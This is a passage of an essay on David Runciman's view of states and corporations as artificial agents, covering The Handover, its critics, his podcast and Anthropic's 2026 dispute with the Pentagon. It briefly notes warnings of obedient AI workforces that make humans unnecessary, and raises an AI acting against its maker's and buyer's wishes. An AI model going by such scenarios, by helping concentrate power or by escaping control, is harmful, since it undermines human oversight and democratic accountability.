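The difference matters most when companies and states use AI to do their work. The researcher Tom Davidson warns that governments or corporations could command "legions" of AI workers programmed to obey completely, according to the European Center for Populism Studies' *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs in future "does not need humans". Current models refuse some requests, but the companies that train them largely decide which ones.

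So the objection weakens the comparison, but it makes Runciman's warning about corporations stronger. A company staffed by obedient machines would be just as hard to punish as Uber, and fewer people could stop it from the inside. His course outline covered the general question of what happens when states and corporations combine their agency with machine learning, but not this danger.

### The Agents and Persons project

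Like Runciman, Huw Price and Karina Vold were thinking about corporations and nations at the centre. Their project, Agents and Persons, used them as models. According to the centre, the project aimed to learn what range of machine agents might be possible and how they would compare with human ones.

This comparison was one of four strands of Price and Vold's project. The other three were mostly about the machines and their effect on people. One was about whether AI systems would always be tools or whether some would become persons with interests and rights. Tools might be easier to control, but machines built as moral agents might look after human interests better. Another was about how capable machines would affect people's sense of themselves, and the third was about whether an AI that could rewrite its own software would keep its original goals.

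In that project, the corporation served as a possible example of a mind unlike ours. Runciman treated it mainly as an example of power that people had created and then struggled to control. The two approaches could easily have informed each other, and Vold was a research fellow at the centre from 2017 to 2020, for most of the time Runciman led his project. But Runciman isn't listed on Agents and Persons, and there is no sign of joint work or of which project took up the comparison first.

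The literature that Runciman found thin in 2020 has since grown. In July 2025, Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI held a two-day conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*. Toni Erskine, whose work had been on Runciman's reading list, spoke about distinguishing the moral agency of humans, institutions and machines. Kendy Hess's keynote treated organisational structure as a form of AI technology, which is close to List's idea of people as hardware. David Storrs-Fox opened the programme by asking whether a group of humans and AI systems could be blameworthy.

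## The Handover and Runciman's views since, 2023 to 2026

### After the project closed

Runciman was still at Cambridge when Politics and Democracy closed in March 2020. By 2021 he was also the founding director of the Centre for the Future of Democracy, part of the university's Bennett Institute for Public Policy. His CRASSH profile mentions the post without a date, but the profile was written before September 2021, because it describes a book published that month as still in progress.

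He has since given up his chair, and the University of Cambridge now lists him as an Honorary Professor of Politics. The university gives no date for the change, but it probably happened after November 2023, when the journalist Helen Lewis introduced him as a professor of politics there in a public conversation published as *Lewis-Runciman transcript*. Much of his public work is now on Past Present Future, a podcast on the history of ideas that he started in 2023. It had reached 305 episodes by May 2026, according to Play Podcasts' *Past Present Future*.

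The Leverhulme centre has new leaders too. Rachel Adams is its executive director. Stephen Cave, who was executive director when the centre opened, is now academic director. Huw Price once held that title.

*The Handover* (Runciman, 2023) came out three years after the project ended, but parts of it are older. Its introduction is called "States, Corporations, Robots", which was also the name of his master's course. The book also reuses a phrase from his 2017 conference biography when it describes a man who writes his engagements in a pocketbook as "franchising out a part of his brain". The note on the author mentions his chair and his time as head of department, but not the centre. The themes carry over from the project years, though that doesn't show he worked them out at the centre.

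### Two Singularities

Futurists use "the Singularity" for a moment when machines become so advanced that they change what it is to be human. Runciman thinks something comparable has already happened. Over the past two centuries, economies grew rapidly after millennia of near stagnation, life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure spread well beyond the elite. He calls this the First Singularity, and credits modern states and corporations with making it possible. He calls the change that AI may bring the Second Singularity, but doesn't claim to know whether it will come.

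The Kirkus review of *The Handover* defines the First and Second Singularity differently from Runciman. It says machines do our work for us in the First, then do our thinking in the Second and discover that we are disposable. This puts both in the future and makes both about machines, which leaves out Runciman's point that people have already been through one singularity and can learn from it.

It is less clear how much states and corporations contributed to the earlier change. Runciman lists other explanations, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck, and there says only that states and corporations "facilitated" it, though a few pages earlier he wrote that the modern world "was built by them". The more cautious claim is easy to accept, since railways and vaccination campaigns needed large organisations. But it also weakens the parallel with AI, because something that facilitates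 a transformation doesn't necessarily control it.

The book is more specific than the earlier talk and diary about which organisations resemble machines. Ancient Rome was immensely powerful, but Runciman doesn't think it was a robot. Modern states and corporations are different because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common, yet a similar blueprint made both prosperous, and it works more or less regardless of who staffs the institutions. Modern states and corporations also came before AI and built it, so he calls them its forerunners and its begetters.

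From this he concludes that the important future relationships will be between artificial agents. He expects states and corporations to fight over who controls AI, with China, the United States, the European Union and India each trying a different arrangement. A worse outcome would be for states and corporations to cooperate with each other and with AI, and leave people out. Until now they have needed people to run them, but Runciman sees that AI could end this dependence, a danger his course outline had not mentioned.

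He therefore rejects the idea of a contest between humans and machines. People on their own would be too weak to affect the outcome, and will have to choose which artificial agents to side with. He proposes choosing the one that "gives us the best chance of still being us".

### Answers and decisions

Runciman separates thinking from acting. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. The architects of a stadium can make decisions together without lifting anything, while the labourers who build it combine their strength but have no say. People usually think and act at the same time, which is perhaps why they expect intelligence and power to go together in machines.

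On his reading of Hobbes, the state belongs on the acting side. It isn't really a robot, because nobody can touch it, and it isn't quite an AI either, because Hobbes never credits it with any intelligence of its own. It is an artificial agent, and what makes it superhuman is the scale of what it does. (He was less careful in front of an audience. He told Lewis that the state was "just a bloody robot".)

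This matters for AI because giving a good answer is different from taking a decision. His chapter on group thinking discusses jelly beans at length, according to Merion West's very warm review of *The Handover*. In the usual demonstration, many people guess how many beans are in a jar. It works because there is a correct number, and the average is often closer to it than almost any single guess.

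Oliver Eagleton, an editor at the New Left Review, describes Runciman's treatment of the invasion of Iraq in a hostile review, *David Runciman's armchair politics* (Eagleton, 2023). By Eagleton's account, the British public rightly doubted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, but Runciman thinks the wider consequences of going to war can't easily be reduced to questions that a crowd is good at answering.

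Eagleton takes this to mean that Runciman would leave such decisions to the state and its most capable representatives. That doesn't follow, because if going to war isn't like counting beans, ministers, generals and AI systems have no correct number to find either. An AI might have estimated the chance that the weapons existed far better than the intelligence services did, but somebody would still have had to decide how many deaths to risk on that estimate and answer for the decision afterwards.

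The book arrives at a trade-off, which Eagleton also reports. Giving AI more political power would produce "better answers" but worse accountability and less humanity. Giving the public more power would do the reverse. This returns to the old project's question about machines and answerability, and adds what each choice would sacrifice. The trade-off may be too simple, because officials who never have to explain themselves tend to stop hearing about their mistakes, so worse accountability can also lead to worse answers.

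The distinction between thinking and acting still holds, but it no longer separates what machines do from what people do. Runciman's examples in 2023 were GPT-4 passing a bar exam and suggesting dinner from a photograph of a fridge. AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves, and a company that lets one run its purchasing is letting it make decisions as well as answer questions.

### What the critics said

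Eagleton's most serious charge is that Runciman leaves out empire. The "we" who handed over control can't include the Indians who died under British rule or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. Runciman does mention colonial exploitation in his introduction, among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash, and he told Lewis that the modern state had created the worst wars in history and was capable of genocide. But he also writes that the human parts of the state "join in willingly", which is false for conquered people. When the East India Company came up in his conversation with Lewis, he used it to point out that Meta and Tesla have no army, but they didn't discuss what the company did with its army.

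The objection weakens the title more than the theory. A machine that some people built and forced on others is still an artificial agent. It is arguably a better model for AI, because a few companies are building AI for everyone else.

Eagleton also disputes the claim about copying. He points out that feudalism spread across much of the world, and that nobody can understand the British and Bolivian states without the wars and revolutions that formed them. Runciman claimed only that older institutions were very hard to transplant, not that nobody ever managed it, and he accepts that no two modern states are identical. The difference in how easily older and modern institutions can be copied is probably real, but it is one of degree, which is a weak basis for saying that a modern state has more in common with a smart machine than with Rome.

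Eagleton also complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and uses it to mean "collective". But Eagleton himself quotes Runciman's description of crowds, which "form and disperse naturally", like groups of animals or rainstorms. A crowd is therefore collective but not artificial, because nobody designed it. Runciman also gives the traditional description of an automaton as something "made not born". That is rough and leaves hard cases, such as a village council that grew up by custom, but it is more of a definition than Eagleton acknowledges.

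A political disagreement underlies these points. Eagleton thinks the state has never stood above society, and has mostly served a class that wanted open markets and cheap labour. Runciman considers the state's impersonality an achievement. He told Lewis that personal politics is "inefficient and corrupt and dangerous", and that people are lucky to live under institutions that no individual can capture. He also said that much of Silicon Valley makes its money by capturing government agencies, and named the investor Peter Thiel as someone who had understood the value of a state monopoly. Here Runciman concedes a good part of Eagleton's case, because a state that a few companies can capture isn't very impersonal.

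Blake Smith's piece for Literary Review, *Cyborgs Old & New*, was much kinder. Smith praised Runciman for making AI look less radically new. He concluded that states and corporations are the best means of restraining AI, but that people will have to repair them first, because they currently use it in ways that undermine freedom. He also called states and corporations "artificial intelligences", a stronger claim than Runciman makes about Hobbes's state.

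Smith doesn't explain how the repair would work, and Runciman's own answer is incomplete. When someone in the audience asked what to do, Lewis suggested taking climate change as the example, and Runciman talked about companies. He said, though he wasn't sure of the figure, that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions. He said changing everyone's habits is very hard but rewiring corporations is not: "It is just very, very political." But most of those emissions come from customers burning the fuel, so rewiring the companies would also change people's habits. His complaint in 2018 about how companies get round the law also suggests that rewiring them is hard.

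Kirkus Reviews found some comfort in the book, partly because Runciman doubts that the digital revolution has achieved much. He asks whether the iPhone has done as much for human well-being as the washing machine. That was a fair question about phones in 2023, but the comparison would be much harder to make with the AI of 2026.

### Sam Altman and the most powerful robot

Runciman spoke to Lewis just after the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the dismissal was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT. OpenAI had started as a non-profit, and its six directors had no duty to maximise returns for investors. A majority of them could remove Altman. Microsoft, one of the biggest investors, heard about the decision a minute beforehand. Runciman concluded that a company's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm or the brains of the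 people who build it.

The outcome was awkward for Runciman. Altman was back within a week, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had voted him out lost their seats. The rules worked as written, but people then overturned the result. Runciman could reply that the threat was credible only because Microsoft, another corporation, had offered everyone a job. Still, the board's power turned out to depend on employees who, unlike software, could threaten to resign.

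In his diary of January 2018, Runciman had called corporations the biggest threat to human survival, but in the November 2023 conversation he put states beside them. He listed four threats, which were killer robots, climate change, bioterrorism or a biological accident, and nuclear war, and said that all of them were in the hands of states and corporations. He thought nuclear war was the most neglected. He worried that China and the United States were building AI weapons because a machine would carry out a threat without qualms, which makes the threat more believable when each side is waiting for the other to back down.

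He now also ranked the state above the company. He said the US state was "still the most powerful robot in the world" because it had nuclear weapons and the dollar. As evidence he cited Libra, Facebook's planned currency, which he said the US Treasury stopped at once. The state did win, but only after more than two years of official pressure, when the project's backers gave up.

### The podcast in 2025 and 2026

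Runciman has continued to discuss these subjects on Past Present Future, mostly by interviewing others. In July 2025 he spoke to the philosopher Shannon Vallor about the myth that technology can be value-free. The episode's description, reproduced in *Hosted by David Runciman* (2025), includes the question of why we let Silicon Valley get away with blaming only the people who use its products. A series on fixing democracy followed that autumn, with episodes on citizens' assemblies and on whether democracy can cope with social media. Podurama's *Past Present Future* also lists a live recording from October called "Who Rules the World? Trump, Tech and the Fight for the Future".

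The episodes closest to the book were four conversations in early 2026 with Luke Kemp, who writes about the collapse of societies. According to Live Radio UK's *Past Present Future*, one question for the last conversation was what makes states and corporations "the agents of doom". Runciman had written in 2023 that if the world ends, states and corporations will have done it. Other episodes in 2026 covered how AI affects the risk of nuclear war and how it is changing work.

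These descriptions are mostly questions, so they are better evidence of what interests him than of what he thinks. They give no sign that he has dropped the comparison or changed his mind about where the danger lies. In 2023 he stressed the institutions around a technology. The episode with Vallor might suggest more interest in the values that designers build into it, but he doesn't necessarily agree with Vallor.

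### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government tests Runciman's claim that states and corporations will fight over AI. It began when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's October 2026 report *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier out of military work, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026.

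The court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* in November 2026. The state objected to a company keeping some control over a machine that the state wanted to use, which is very nearly the conflict Runciman predicted in his book. The state won this time, as it had with Libra. The comparison is not Runciman's own, since the book came out three years before the ruling.

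It is harder to say that "the state" did this as a single agent. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. If officials were punishing a company for what it said, the case looks like the personal politics that an impersonal state is supposed to prevent. Runciman had warned Lewis that Donald Trump was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine". But one could equally say that the machine was working, because judges were checking officials. His theory fits either reading, which makes it difficult to prove wrong. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and in mid-November the ruling still stood.

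The case also doesn't show what would happen if an AI system did something that neither its maker nor its buyer wanted. Both sides were arguing about who should control Claude, and both assumed that someone would control it.

It also isn't obvious whom Runciman's reader should side with. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board, which is a good reason to let the government decide how its armed forces use AI. But it was Anthropic that asked for limits on surveillance, and as machines replace soldiers and officials who might have refused an order, a supplier that refuses may be one of the few checks left.
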